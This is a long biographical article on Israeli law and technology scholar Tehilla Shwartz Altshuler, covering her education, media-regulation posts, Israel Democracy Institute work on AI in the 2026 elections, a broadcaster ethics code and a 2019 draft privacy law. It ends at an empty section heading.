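# Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler: Professional Biography of an Israeli Scholar of Law and Technology

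## How did Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler train, and how did she enter media policy?

Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler is an Israeli scholar of law and technology. According to her Internet Policy Review author profile, she is a senior fellow at the Israel Democracy Institute (IDI) and heads its Democracy in the Information Age program. She started out in media law and now writes mainly about regulating artificial intelligence.

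The IDI is an independent, nonpartisan research institute in Jerusalem that studies Israeli government and society and proposes policy. Earlier in her career, Shwartz Altshuler worked for the Second Authority for Television and Radio, which regulates commercial broadcasting in Israel and, unlike the IDI, can make rules. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, created the Second Authority by a 1990 law, and it started work in September 1991. Until then, most Israeli radio and television was public. The Second Authority runs the tenders for private channels and stations, picks the operators and supervises what they broadcast, including whether enough of it is Israeli-made. A fifteen-member council leads it.

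### Law degree and doctorate

Shwartz Altshuler earned both her law degrees at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. She completed her LLB summa cum laude, according to Utopia Fest's biography *Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler*. She joined the Israeli bar in 1999. Her doctoral thesis was about the ownership of print newspapers.

Utopia Fest lists her doctorate as a "PhD", while the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler* lists it as an "LLD" (doctor of laws). These are almost certainly the same degree.

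The sources disagree more seriously about the year. Utopia Fest and the Jerusalem Press Club's *Tehilla Schwartz Alstshuler* (the misspelling is the club's) both give 2004, while another published biography gives 1995. The two texts that give 2004 match nearly sentence for sentence, including the list of her books, so they amount to one piece of evidence.

That earlier date is hard to believe. It would mean that she completed a doctorate in law four years before she joined the bar and eight years before her postdoctoral fellowship at Harvard in 2003–2004. Neither is impossible, but Utopia Fest places the Harvard year after "the completion of her doctoral studies", and a doctorate from the early 2000s fits that much better. Even 2004 doesn't fit exactly, since the fellowship began in 2003, but perhaps she finished the thesis that year and the university conferred the degree the next. A library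 record of the thesis would be better evidence than any of these biographies, and neither of the two that give 2004 cites one.

### Why newspaper ownership is a legal question

It is not obvious that the law has any business with who owns a newspaper. Television is the easier case. The state awards a limited number of franchises, so it can set conditions on who gets one, and to do that it needs a way of finding out who really controls a company. The Knesset's *חוק הרשות השניה לטלויזיה ורדיו, התש"ן-1990* (1990), the law that set up the Second Authority, opens with definitions suited to this job. It counts four "means of control" in a company:

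- a vote in the general meeting
- the right to appoint directors or the general manager
- a share in the profits
- a share in whatever assets remain after the company winds up and pays its debts

An "interested party" is anyone who holds at least ten percent of the issued capital or of one of these means of control, has the right to appoint the general manager or ten percent of the directors, or serves as a director or general manager. Someone with three percent of the shares and the right to appoint the general manager therefore counts, even though they would look like a minor investor from the share register alone.

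Newspaper publishers don't use broadcast frequencies or need franchises, so state limits on who may own a paper, or how many papers one person may own, look much like interference with the press.

American courts have given the press broad protection from such meddling, as Peled (2025) recounts in *Whose Freedom of the Press Is It Anyway?*. In *CBS v. DNC* (1973), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech and a free press, did not require a broadcaster to air anti-war advertisements: "Editing is what editors are for." A year later, in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, it ruled that the First Amendment bars the law from overriding what an editor decides, even when the decision is unfair. In 2014 a federal court gave the same kind of protection to a search engine that skewed its results to suppress certain political views.

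Peled's title points to the problem with these rulings. They protect whoever controls the editing, and at a privately owned newspaper that is ultimately the owner, who can hire and dismiss the editor. They don't help a journalist whose story the owner kills, or the readers who never see it. If a few people own most of the newspapers, press freedom in this sense belongs mostly to them.

A rule about ownership, such as a cap on how many papers one person may own, is one possible solution because it does not control what editors print. But a government could design the cap to target one hostile publisher, and the cap could stop a larger group from buying a failing paper that may not survive otherwise.

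How much weight these dangers deserve depends partly on what one thinks press freedom is for. Guy Pessach (פסח), in *הבסיס העיוני של עיקרון חופש הביטוי ומעמדה המשפטי של העיתונות*, an article on the theory of free expression and the legal status of the press, treats freedom of the press separately from the general freedom of expression. He discusses free expression as a means of supplying public goods, which also benefit people who have not paid for them. For example, a newspaper's exposure of a corrupt minister helps citizens who never bought the paper. He also discusses the justifications for giving the press its own rights and duties, which derive from its functions in society. If the press has such duties, a law on ownership is fairly easy to defend as a way of securing them, but it is much harder to defend if press freedom is only the owner's personal freedom of speech.

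### Fellowships in the United States

Shwartz Altshuler has held three academic-year fellowships at American universities. She was a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard's school of public policy, the John F. Kennedy School of Government, in 2003–2004. She was then a visiting scholar in Near Eastern and Judaic Studies at Brandeis University in 2007–2008 and at Harvard's Center for Middle Eastern Studies in 2009–2010. The dates of the two later stays come from Utopia Fest and the departments from the Israel Democracy Institute's *Dr. Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler*; neither source gives both.

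The Kennedy School is a natural place for someone who works on media regulation. The other two hosts, a department of Judaic studies and a Middle East centre, are less expected, and the biographies don't describe her work there. It may have related to a second interest listed by Utopia Fest, Hebrew literature and intertextuality, the study of how texts draw on other texts. In 2010 she published an article on the Book of Jonah and feminist interpretation of the Bible, in a volume on how Judaism, Christianity and Islam read Jonah. The subject would suit either host, but it is only a guess that she wrote the article during one of those fellowships.

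A lawyer would have fitted in at the Harvard centre. The Harvard Center for Middle Eastern Studies' *CMES Newsletter* (2010) reports more than 100 seminars, lectures, workshops and other events in 2009–2010, attended by over 3,000 people. In May 2010 the historian Engin Akarli gave the centre's Gibb Lectures, three talks on Ottoman legal history, including one on how Ottoman courts handled non-Muslims. Baber Johansen, who took over as director that summer, is a scholar of Islamic law.

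### Teaching

Her longest university teaching post seems to have been at the Hebrew University's Federmann School of Public Policy. In her first-person OECD biography, *Dr. Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler*, she writes that she was "a Public Law Professor" there for over a decade. Public law covers the powers of the state and its dealings with citizens, so it is close to her work on regulators. Utopia Fest calls her an adjunct professor, which usually means a teacher outside the permanent faculty. Both titles can be right, because "professor" in her own account probably describes the job and not an academic rank, since the biographies all call her "Dr."

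Neither Utopia Fest nor the Jerusalem Press Club gives the years she started or stopped teaching at Federmann. Utopia Fest's text, which dates from 2012 or later because it lists a book from that year, describes the post in the present tense. The Jerusalem Press Club's version of the same text uses the past tense.

Before that, she was on the faculty of the political science and communications departments at Bar-Ilan University, near Tel Aviv, according to Utopia Fest. She has also taught at Hadassah Academic College in Jerusalem. According to Cybertech Israel, she has been a visiting professor at the Jio Institute in Mumbai since 2024, and that year she wrote a report on cooperation between Israel and India over AI regulation. The biographies list no courses at these three institutions, so the only subject she is recorded as teaching is public law, at Federmann.

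### Research at the Second Authority

Shwartz Altshuler entered media policy as head of the Second Authority's research and development department. The Utopia Fest and Jerusalem Press Club biographies, which are the same text, list her in the post "during 2011". Another biography gives 2010.

The Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 24 מישיבת הוועדה לזכויות הילד* (2009), the minutes of a Committee on the Rights of the Child meeting on 17 November 2009, provides some evidence about the dates. The Second Authority's delegation included its director general, its spokeswoman and a Noa Elefant-Lefler, whose title in the uncorrected minutes is roughly "manager of department and development and chief of staff". That makes little sense, and the typist probably dropped the word "research". If so, someone else was running the department in late 2009. Shwartz Altshuler was a visiting scholar at Harvard that academic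 year anyway, so she can hardly have started before the summer of 2010. Most likely she began in the second half of 2010 and stayed into 2011, which would make both dates correct. This is an inference, though, and "2011" is the safer short form because at least one biography ties the whole post to that year.

It is less clear whether she took over all of her predecessor's work. The Second Authority publishes an academic communication journal jointly with the Israel Communication Association and has a representative on its editorial board. Media Frames' *מסגרות מדיה* (2010), the journal's fifth issue, lists Noa Lefler-Elefant, evidently that predecessor, as the representative. The eighth issue, Media Frames' *מסגרות מדיה* (2012), still lists her, after the year in which Shwartz Altshuler headed the department. Perhaps the seat did not come with the post, or Shwartz Altshuler held the post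 only temporarily and Lefler-Elefant returned to it.

None of her biographies describes the job, but these records give some idea of it. The journal shows that the regulator kept formal ties with university research. The 2009 committee meeting was about children, fear and current-affairs programmes for young viewers, which suggests that the department's head might have to help answer legislators' questions about what broadcasters show. A later appointment shows what sort of research the regulator could use. Sharon (2016) reports that Ayelet Baram-Tsabari, a science communication researcher at the Technion in Haifa, had become chair of the Second Authority's research committee. She wanted Israeli media to be a more reliable source on health and science, and thought it would help to know what other countries were doing and "to gauge public opinion in Israel on this topic". This was five years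 after Shwartz Altshuler's time and concerned a committee, not the department, so it is only a rough guide to Shwartz Altshuler's duties.

The regulator also had to deal with the subject of her thesis. On 22 November 2011 the Knesset's Economics Committee discussed media concentration and cross-ownership, where one owner holds different kinds of outlets, such as a newspaper and a stake in a television channel. Cross-ownership is awkward for a broadcasting regulator, which supervises the owner's channel but not the newspaper. The Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 665 מישיבת ועדת הכלכלה* (2011) lists the Second Authority's director general, Menashe Samira, and its legal adviser, Hila Shamir, among those present, along with a lawyer for the commercial broadcaster Reshet.

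## What has she done at the Israel Democracy Institute, and what is her position now?

Shwartz Altshuler was a senior fellow at the IDI and head of its Democracy in the Information Age program before the Knesset election of 27 October 2026. She still held both posts on 1 December, when the institute's page for the program, which uses its other English name, *Democracy in the Digital Age Program*, listed her as "Head; Senior Fellow".

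### Her posts in order

None of her biographies gives the year she joined the institute. The earliest sign of her there is her response to the attorney general's announcement on 30 May 2012 that he would indict Uri Blau, a *Haaretz* journalist, for aggravated espionage. The institute's *Media Reform* introduces her in that response as a senior researcher and head of the Media Reform Project. She had been at the Second Authority in 2010 or 2011, so she probably moved to the institute between 2011 and the spring of 2012. She could also have worked at the institute before then, since "senior" is an odd title for a newcomer.

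She was still running Media Reform in June 2014, when she wrote about gag orders and military censorship after the kidnapping of three Israeli teenagers. She also headed an Open Government project, on publishing government data and decisions by default rather than on request, but there is no firm date for when she did so. The institute's site now lists Media Reform, but not Open Government, as part of her program.

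She has held her present titles since at least January 2021, when the English summary of a study of online campaigning that she wrote with the legal scholar Guy Lurie listed her as a senior fellow and head of the program (Shwartz Altshuler, 2021). No source gives the year the program began. The program's page lists articles dating back to the failed coup in Turkey in 2016, but the institute may have added older articles after the program began.

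### What the programs worked on

Media Reform dealt with the press and broadcasting. It helped officials design Israel's new broadcasting authority, worked on reforming the military censorship rules, and proposed ways to limit advertising that the audience doesn't recognise as advertising.

One of the institute's positions is close to the subject of her doctorate. It published a legal opinion against a bill "for the Advancement and Protection of Print Journalism", which would have banned anyone from giving away a full-sized daily newspaper. Like a cap on ownership, such a ban can target a single publisher. Shwartz Altshuler defended the institute's efforts to save the newspaper *Makor Rishon* in an op-ed answering charges of bias.

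The wider program covers AI, social media, surveillance and cyber security. One example is its response to phone tracking during the coronavirus pandemic. From mid-March 2020 the government had the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, search its database of phone metadata to find out where infected people had been and who had been near them. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, no other democracy did this. The institute's experts urged the Knesset to regulate contact tracing and to encourage locally developed apps in malls, workplaces and schools instead.

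The program also made recommendations on using medical data for purposes other than treating the patient. Israel has an unusually large store of computerised health records, and Shwartz Altshuler warned in the technology publication TechCrunch about the dangers of exploiting it.

She was working on elections by 2015, when she and Lurie published a policy study on reforming election propaganda law. An institute opinion of June 2026 cites that study. In their later study, summarized in English in 2021, they wanted the chair of the Central Elections Committee, which runs national elections, to be able to issue restraining orders against campaigns that misuse voters' data. They also wanted the chair to be able to stop propaganda that breaks laws other than the Election Propaganda Law, but only in exceptional cases that severely threaten a free and fair election.

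### Curses, amulets and chatbots

The 2026 election was Israel's first since AI image, video and text tools became widely available. Jewish Insider's *Experts raise red flags over AI’s potential to disrupt Israel’s next election* (December 2025) quoted Shwartz Altshuler as saying that most of these tools were in "a grey area" and that campaigns "will do what they want". A political strategist had told her that you win the election first and then find out whether what you did was legal.

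In her op-ed *Israel’s first AI-era elections will put democracy to the test*, Shwartz Altshuler points to Section 122 of the Knesset Elections Law, on "electoral corruption", which prohibits influencing voters by curses, ostracism, boycotts and amulets. She asks what the curses, amulets and boycotts of 2026 are, and warns that unless these terms are given updated meanings, election integrity will become an empty slogan.

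The comparison is better than it may look, because a curse gives voters no reason to prefer a candidate but works on their fear, as an amulet works on their hope of protection. She similarly describes AI messaging as "an emotional pressure point" fitted to one person's fears, anger or hopes. The other new dangers she describes are a flood of generated content that makes it hard to tell what is real, and chatbots that act as political consultants to voters.

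But in the op-ed she only raises the question, without offering a test for when an appeal to fear or hope becomes illegitimate. A modern Section 122 would need one, because ordinary campaign speeches also make such appeals, whereas an amulet is easy to recognise.

She explains why dealing with "isolated pieces of content" is not enough. AI can write dozens of versions of the same message, so automated systems have trouble linking them to one campaign. A false story can start on Telegram, move to X and reach the television news by evening, and the election may be over before a platform responds.

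Removing content does not help against the "liars' dividend", where a politician dismisses a genuine recording as an AI fake, because there is no fake to remove. Taking down one post also would not undo efforts to skew the answers of chatbots, which people ask in private whom to vote for. She told Jewish Insider that some actors had already set up fake news sites and planted material on Reddit for this purpose.

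Yuval Dror, a former dean of media studies at Israel's College of Management, was sceptical in the same article. He thought people usually recognise AI video and expected it mainly to save campaigns money. He worried more about generated text, which can make a handful of people look like a grassroots movement. Shwartz Altshuler largely agrees with him on that point.

### From a ban to a label

On 22 January 2026 the governing Likud party posted a fabricated picture of its rivals Naftali Bennett and Yair Lapid hand in hand with the leaders of Arab parties. The Jewish Chronicle reports that the caption was "Coalition of the Servants" and that Bennett complained to the police. His side also asked the elections committee to order the removal of the image and make Likud publish a clarification, according to *Deepfake and Election Campaign Law*, a note by the law firm S. Horowitz.

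Shwartz Altshuler responded in the Israel Democracy Institute's *The Fabricated Bennett/Lapid Image and the New Age of Election Propaganda* by proposing that the committee ban campaigns from publishing any AI-generated material portraying their rivals. The committee could treat such material as unfair interference under Section 13 of the Election Propaganda Law, without a new law, which she doubted the Knesset would pass. She was also unenthusiastic about labels. A general notice that AI made an image doesn't tell the viewer whether the people in it are fake or only the background, and platforms correctly labelled fewer than a third of AI images and videos in the studies she cited.

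By June there was a labelling bill after all, and she supported it. Lurie, Shwartz Altshuler and colleagues (2026), in an opinion sent to the Knesset's constitution committee on 21 June, called a duty to label AI content in election propaganda vital but found the bill too broad:

- It covered content made by "digital means", which could include a document typed in Word.
- It applied to "election propaganda", a term the law doesn't define.
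- It put the duty on whoever publishes, which could catch someone who innocently shares a post.

Their alternative covered only "election ads", which the law already defines as propaganda by candidates, parties and bodies working with them, or paid propaganda. Such an ad would need a clear label if an AI system had created or materially changed it and a reasonable person might not realise this. Swapping a face or voice, adding an event that never happened or changing what someone said would count as material changes, but correcting spelling, translating or adjusting the lighting would not.

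In the opinion, Lurie and colleagues acknowledge that a label doesn't necessarily make a message less persuasive, as several studies have found, and that labels can disappear when people forward content. But they argue that labels are meant to let voters know what they are looking at, and that nobody abolishes the duty to name an ad's sponsor just because someone could crop the name out. They also cite experiments in which people told AI images from real ones only 52–54 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, and caught about 73 percent of cloned voices even after a warning. These results count against relying on voters to spot fakes, though neither figure is about video, the medium Dror was least worried about.

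Her ban and her label both apply to one item at a time, which is the approach her op-ed criticised. The opinion leaves poisoned chatbots and automated persuasion for separate regulation, which is a partial concession. One of its suggestions does go beyond single items. The law would presume that someone had paid for a plainly inauthentic burst of activity, such as a network of linked accounts appearing all at once, and the activity would need a label unless the people behind it could show otherwise.

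### Free speech, satire and parody

Rules on political content are dangerous because politicians and officials write and enforce them, and they often restrict criticism of politicians. Satire is a particular problem. Cartoonists have always been free to draw a minister doing something the minister never did, and an AI image can serve the same purpose. In 2025 Idit Silman, an Israeli minister, posted a picture of the French president kissing the leader of Hamas. It was crude, but few people would likely take it for a photograph.

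Shwartz Altshuler's January proposal makes no exception for this kind of thing. It would ban any AI material portraying a rival, whether an obvious joke or a forgery, and a party could get round the ban by hiring an illustrator.

She answers the general concern in the June opinion, arguing that a label neither forbids the use of AI nor limits what the message may say. That is a fair reply to a charge of censorship, but it doesn't fully settle the matter for satirists, because a compulsory notice can spoil a parody. The opinion doesn't mention satire or parody. Its wording would still exempt much of both, since an independent satirist is neither a party nor paid by one, and a picture that no reasonable person would take for real needs no label.

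She had sided with free speech before, when the government proposed the "Facebook Bill", which would have allowed it to get posts removed from social networks. She wrote that the bill would probably lead to disproportionate censorship. Her support for labels fits that position much better than the January ban does.

### The disclosure rules of July 2026

Shwartz Altshuler had told Jewish Insider that new legislation was unlikely before the vote, and that the committee's chair, the conservative Supreme Court justice Noam Sohlberg, was unlikely to press for it. But the Knesset did amend the propaganda law, and on 26 July 2026 Sohlberg's committee published disclosure rules under it.

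Ravia and Hammer (2026) describe the rules in *Israel Issues Deepfake Disclosure Rules for Election Campaign Publications*. A campaign that publishes a deepfake must attach either a written notice or one of two standard symbols, one for content made wholly or mostly by digital means and one for content materially altered by digital editing. In print and in digital images, the text must be at least five percent of the content's height or 10 points, whichever is greater. A video must carry the notice throughout, and a sound recording must have it read out at the beginning and the end. Anyone who follows the rules is presumed to have met the legal duty of disclosure.

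No source credits her with the labelling requirement in the bill. Israel Democracy Institute's *Ensuring the Integrity of the 2026 Elections* (2026), a brochure that is also an appeal for support, claims that the institute "secured" the requirement on the basis of its research. It doesn't name her, and the institute is not a neutral judge of its own influence. The requirement can't have come from the June opinion, which comments on a bill that already contained one.

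The opinion did suggest that the chair issue guidelines, and its draft included the option of two separate marks and a label that stays on screen throughout a video. Sohlberg's committee may have taken these from the institute, or both may have borrowed from the European Union's new guidance, which the opinion recommends as a model. The institute clearly did not get the change it wanted on one point, since the rules still use the term "digital means".

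### What happened in the campaign

Shortly before the rules came out, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu posted an AI video of his rival Gadi Eisenkot, a former army chief. In it, Eisenkot runs towards a young man with open arms, then turns away and embraces Mansour Abbas, an Arab party leader. Ynetnews' *Netanyahu AI video sparks outrage over figure resembling Eisenkot's fallen son* reports that many viewers thought the young man looked like Eisenkot's son Gal, who was killed fighting in Gaza. A label would have done little to prevent the outrage, because the content upset people whether or not they knew it was AI.

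An Open University project then measured how much AI the parties were using. Calcalist's *1,097 AI posts and counting* reported its first findings. Since 28 July, 12.7 percent of posts by parties and politicians had used AI at least in part, and Likud's politicians were responsible for 70 percent of those posts. Voters often struggled to recognise the AI content. The number of deepfakes jumped in October, and Yuval Einhorn's 19 October column in the business daily Globes reported a record 35 on each of three consecutive days.

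In an opinion of 4 September 2026, Shwartz Altshuler wrote about the danger of parties collecting data from polling stations on who has already voted. A party that knows this in real time, and already has a profile of each voter, can spend the day urging its supporters to vote or discouraging its opponents' supporters from voting.

Her op-ed had imagined election-day fakes about violence at polling stations, a postponed vote and hacked results. The monitoring group FakeReporter found less spectacular material. Kahan (2026), in the Ynet news article *תורים שלא היו, פתקים שלא הושחתו*, reports AI-made images, false claims of fraud at polling stations and suspected Iranian interference. Netanyahu had shared some of the misleading posts. This fits her broader warning that campaigns would fight over whether people vote and whether they accept the result, although a false claim of fraud doesn't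 need AI.

It is unknown whether any of it changed votes. After the election, Einhorn (אינהורן, 2026) found in *בחירות ה־AI הראשונות הסתיימו. מה למדנו מהן?* that the parties that posted more AI content did not always get more attention for it, which gives Dror some support. The effect of chatbots is harder to assess because outsiders can't see the conversations. In an Israel Internet Association survey, covered in Ynetnews' *One in four Israelis may use AI to decide vote in election*, a quarter of Israelis said they might use AI to help them choose. Labels on campaign videos do not address the answers chatbots gave them.

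## Which public and advisory posts has she held?

Outside the Israel Democracy Institute, Shwartz Altshuler has mostly served on bodies that deal with journalism, along with a few concerned with archives, ethics and higher education. Her best-documented current post is on the executive committee of the Open University, Israel's distance-learning university, which is listed in the April 2026 biography printed with Shwartz Altshuler and Sierra (2026), *Safeguarding in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. The institute also lists her as a member of the Supreme Council of Archives and as overseer of the Journalists' Association's ethics tribunal. Those two posts are probably current as well, but the institute's biography seems not to have been revised lately, since its text still describes a book from July 2023 as recent.

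### Commercial television

One published biography lists her as a member of the Shechter Committee of 2014. The communications minister, Gilad Erdan, appointed ten experts on 4 February that year to propose rules for the future of commercial television, according to *Audio-visual regulation transition in Israel* (2016), a journal article about the committee's work. Amit Schejter, whose name the press also spells Shechter, chaired the committee. The other members included academics, people from the internet and advertising industries, and broadcasting regulators, according to law.co.il's *Committee to review regulating TV content delivered over the Internet in Israel* (2014).

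The committee had to decide what to do about television delivered over the internet. Cable and satellite companies needed licences and had to meet conditions that streaming services did not, and Erdan wanted "a level playing field".

In its interim report that August, the committee proposed exempting new entrants from regulation at first and tightening the rules as their market share grew. The established cable and satellite companies, Hot and Yes, would get lighter rules if they lost share. The proposal would spare small newcomers the cost of compliance, but a company with a small share of the television market isn't always small. Globes' *Erdan plans closing Communications Ministry* (2014) names two planned entrants, Cellcom and Partner, which were phone companies with shares listed in New York.

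The committee also wanted a new communications authority to replace the ministry, but that did not happen. The State Comptroller of Israel (2020) found that public committees had been recommending changes to the structure of broadcasting regulation for about two decades. The government had adopted such recommendations, most recently in 2015, but had not carried them out.

Shwartz Altshuler returned to the subject in a written submission for a Knesset committee meeting on 14 February 2018. The existing law required the broadcasting regulator to give expression to Israel's cultural diversity and range of opinions. A bill would have replaced this aim with encouraging competition, partly by lowering barriers to entry.

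She objected that broadcasting still needed a plurality of ideas. She found it odd that the bill's supporters disagreed, since much of their purpose was to save Channel 20, a right-wing channel that added a different voice. Competition doesn't guarantee variety, because several channels can chase the same viewers, though the supporters could have replied that lower barriers let a channel like Channel 20 on air.

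She also asked why the bill replaced the aim of promoting Israeli creative work with investment in "local productions", a term that includes Israeli versions of foreign quiz shows.

### Press bodies and a code for reporting sexual assault

Shwartz Altshuler joined the board of the Jerusalem Press Club, which hosts foreign journalists, in 2014 and became a public representative on the National Press Council in 2015. She was still on the Press Council's board in November 2019. Her April 2026 biography and the institute's current one mention neither body, so she may have left both.

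The Israel Press Council writes ethical rules for Israeli journalism. Its *Rules of Professional Ethics of Journalism* (1996), which it has amended several times, defines "newspaper" to include online and electronic media, as well as the owner, the publisher and the responsible editor. An owner therefore has ethical duties under the rules, which is relevant to the subject of her doctorate.

She had already proposed rules of this kind in March 2014, in an ethics code for media coverage of sexual offences written with Liat Klein, the legal adviser to Israel's association of rape crisis centres. They defined "sexual assault" as any act or remark of a sexual nature without the free consent of both sides, and kept "sex offences" for crimes under the penal law. A reporter could describe what a victim went through without first deciding which crime it was, though the broad term could make a remark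 sound like a physical attack.

### The public broadcaster's code of ethics

Her code for the public broadcaster had more practical effect. A 2014 Knesset law created the broadcaster, known as Kan, which went on air on 15 May 2017, according to State Media Monitor's *Israeli Broadcasting Public Corporation (IPBC)*. Its governing council approved the code that August, as recorded in Kan's procedure for its ethics committee. The Israel Democracy Institute credits Shwartz Altshuler with composing the code; more exactly, she headed the commission that drew it up.

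The code's most distinctive rule replaces objectivity with transparency, so a Kan journalist may express a personal opinion on air as long as the audience can tell it is personal. Another rule requires journalists to avoid conflicts of interest and personal benefits. This description comes from *Why does a broadcaster need a code of ethics at all?*, a newspaper column by Medad and Pollak attacking the code, so the opinion rule may be stricter than they make it sound.

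Yisrael Medad and Eli Pollak belong to Israel's Media Watch, a group that monitors broadcasters for bias. They give the example of Arieh Golan, who opens his news programme with his own opinion and then interviews someone on the same issue. They ask whether that interview can be fair. Golan's transparency lets listeners allow for his views, but it doesn't help a guest who disagrees with him.

Shwartz Altshuler argued that the change was needed because the old approach had failed. According to Medad and Pollak, she said that nobody obeyed the existing journalists' code or suffered for breaking it, and that public trust in the media had fallen from 50 to 25 percent in ten years. Those are good reasons to try something else, though they don't show that transparency will restore trust. The two critics also complained that the commission had worked in secret, without inviting public comment, which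 is a fair objection to a code built on transparency.

The new code didn't solve the problem of enforcement either, because the internal ethics committee set up under it at Kan has no power to punish staff. The committee consists of journalists and a management representative, and a veteran journalist from outside Kan chairs it. It publishes its opinions on matters of principle without identifying the journalist concerned.

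The committee can still influence what Kan broadcasts. According to a later decision, in January 2021 it called Kan's evening news interview with a man convicted of trying to murder his wife an ethical failure. It recommended that Kan rarely interview people suspected, accused or convicted of serious violence, and that journalists first justify any such interview to the head of the division.

In 2024 the committee discussed public criticism of Kan by its employees. It affirmed their right to criticise but advised them to try internal channels first. Kan's director general took part in one of the two discussions, which is awkward because they concerned employees' freedom to criticise their employer.

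Since 2023 Shwartz Altshuler has also had a role in enforcing ethics outside Kan, at the Journalists' Association. The institute describes her as "entrusted with overseeing" the association's ethics tribunal, which could mean that she judges cases or supervises those who do.

### The 2019 draft privacy law

Her largest project of this kind was a bill to replace Israel's privacy law entirely. The institute's biography says that in 2018–2019 she headed a team from government, industry, universities and civil society to draft it. But *Privacy Protection Bill, 2019-5779* (Aridor-Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler, 2019) dates the project's start to May 2016, when the two launched it with Haim Ravia, who heads the cyber law group at the law firm Pearl Cohen. Perhaps the biography counts only the last two years, when the team was writing the text. The project was the institute's own initiative,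 so the officials who took part did not commit the government to anything.

The basic rule of the existing law, from 1981, was that nobody may infringe another person's privacy without consent. Aridor-Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler thought this rule had become largely fictitious. Most people don't read terms of service, and even those who do can't foresee every later use of their data. For example, parents might agree to cameras in a preschool to keep the children safe, and software might later use the footage to rank the children by ability. One person's consent can also expose others, as when someone shares genetic data that reveals facts about relatives.

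Their solution was to list the legitimate grounds for using personal information and put consent last. A company would have to justify how it used the data, and could not simply rely on a user having clicked "agree". Users could withdraw consent at any time, which would give companies a reason to ask for it only as a last resort.

This better reflects how people behave online, but people can't refuse a company that doesn't need their permission, so much depends on how broad the other grounds are and who polices them. As a concession to industry, the draft also let companies use data for a purpose "similar" to the original one, which means someone would have to decide whether ranking preschool children is similar to keeping them safe.

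The team therefore proposed a stronger regulator and new rights for individuals:

- The Privacy Protection Authority would become independent, with its own budget and control over hiring.
- People could ask for an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affected their legal rights or duties, move their data to another service, and in some cases have it deleted.
- Using the data of children under 13 would require a parent's consent, and for sensitive data the age would be 16.
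- Organisations would no longer have to register their databases with the state, a duty that the authorities had barely enforced.

The draft went beyond ordinary data protection in two places. One was its statement of purpose, which included safeguarding "a sound democratic process", because detailed voter profiles could help someone manipulate an election. The two authors compared this with freedom of expression, which began as each person's right to speak and came to protect public debate as a whole. They acknowledged that nobody had yet shown fully convincingly that a system could find persuadable people and change their minds.

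The draft would also have abolished the security services' general exemption from liability for infringing privacy and required a separate law to set out what surveillance they could carry out. Such a law would have had to cover cases like the Shin Bet's tracking of coronavirus patients' phones, which began about four months after the draft was published.

In support of privacy, Aridor-Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler also argued that constant monitoring had left China with "no inherent innovation", so it had to procure new ideas abroad. Chinese companies' own work in AI refutes this, but the case for privacy doesn't depend on it.

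### What became of the draft

The Knesset did not adopt it. The government kept the 1981 law and amended it. In July 2020 the Ministry of Justice published a narrower bill that took some terms from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and revised the registration duty. Ravia, Hammer and Shoval (2020) write in *Draft Bill to Amend the Israeli Privacy Law* that the ministry planned two more bills, including one on enforcement. In an opinion of 4 August 2020, the institute traced most of the July bill to a government draft from 2012.

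The cabinet approved a further bill, Amendment 14, in November 2021. The law firm DLA Piper lists its main changes as fines of up to 3.2 million shekels, less registration of databases and updated definitions. All of these resemble parts of the institute's draft, but that is poor evidence of influence, and no source credits Shwartz Altshuler's team with the reform. The Israel Tech Policy Institute's *Review of the Israeli Protection of Privacy Bill (Amendment 14), 2021* (2021) shows that an official team had already recommended less registration and stronger enforcement in January 2007. Shwartz Altshuler's team also adapted its own enforcement provisions from an earlier government bill.

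The Israel Democracy Institute argued in *הצעת חוק הגנת הפרטיות (תיקון 14), התשפ"ב–2022* (2023), a letter to the Knesset's constitution committee, that the bill did not go far enough and that legislators had to update the substance of privacy law at the same time. The Knesset passed the bill in August 2024, renumbered as Amendment 13, without the wholesale rewrite the institute wanted. The amendment took effect in August 2025.

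The amendment differs most from the 2019 draft in keeping consent central. In February 2025 the Privacy Protection Authority published a draft opinion on interpreting the consent requirement, and the institute's reply welcomed the work as serious and thorough. The amendment also did not create general rights to delete data or move it to another service. *Reforming Privacy Law in Israel* (Aridor Hershkovitz, 2026), by her co-author on the 2019 draft, examines the remaining gaps.

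Since 2011 the European Union has recognised Israel's privacy protection as adequate, which lets companies transfer Europeans' data there easily. In Calcalist's *Israel's Privacy Laws Dawdling Will Be Catastrophic, Says Law Researcher*, Shwartz Altshuler warned that people in the industry expected Israel to lose this status. But the European Commission renewed it in January 2024, before the Knesset had passed the reform, though Israel had by then adopted special rules for data arriving from Europe.

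### Other boards and the 2022 list

Shwartz Altshuler has served on the Supreme Council of Archives, which advises the state on its archives, including which records to keep. The post suits someone who has worked on freedom of information, because the public can't request a document that the state has destroyed. None of her biographies gives the year she joined.

Utopia Festival's *Tehilla Shwartz*, an undated biography, also lists her as a board member of the Israeli Digital Rights Movement, which campaigns for privacy and other rights online, and the Center for Ethics in Jerusalem, which promotes discussion of ethics in public and professional life. Her April 2026 biography mentions neither, and there is no firm evidence that she still serves on these boards. In 2019 she was also a senior research fellow at the Hebrew University's Federmann Cyber Security Center, which is separate from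 the Federmann School of Public Policy, where she taught.

In 2022 the technology site Tech12 named her one of 12 influential figures in Israeli tech policy. Cybertech Israel attributes the selection to Tech12, while the institute mentions it without saying who made it.

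## What has she published, and what does she argue about AI?

Shwartz Altshuler's earlier books and studies cover online journalism, freedom of information (with Yonatan Arbel), open government, privacy, branded content and journalists' sources. Her biographies give publication dates for some of these that differ by a year or so. Most of the works concern what the public can find out, either from the state or about the media. Freedom of information law, for instance, lets people request documents and data held by government bodies, and a rule on branded content lets them see when an advertiser has paid for what they are reading.

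The dates of her later studies are more certain because she cites them in the footnotes of her 2026 book with Sierra. In 2021 she published the first part of an introduction to cyber security with Rachel Aridor and Ido Sivan-Sevilla. In 2022 she and Gadi Perel published a model for making algorithms more transparent. In February 2025 she and a group that included Boris Müller and Romi Mikulinsky published recommendations on "phygital" public spaces, where devices such as smart glasses lay digital information over a real street. The 2026 book draws on the last two studies in its discussion of biased algorithms and smart glasses.

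### *Human, Machine, State*

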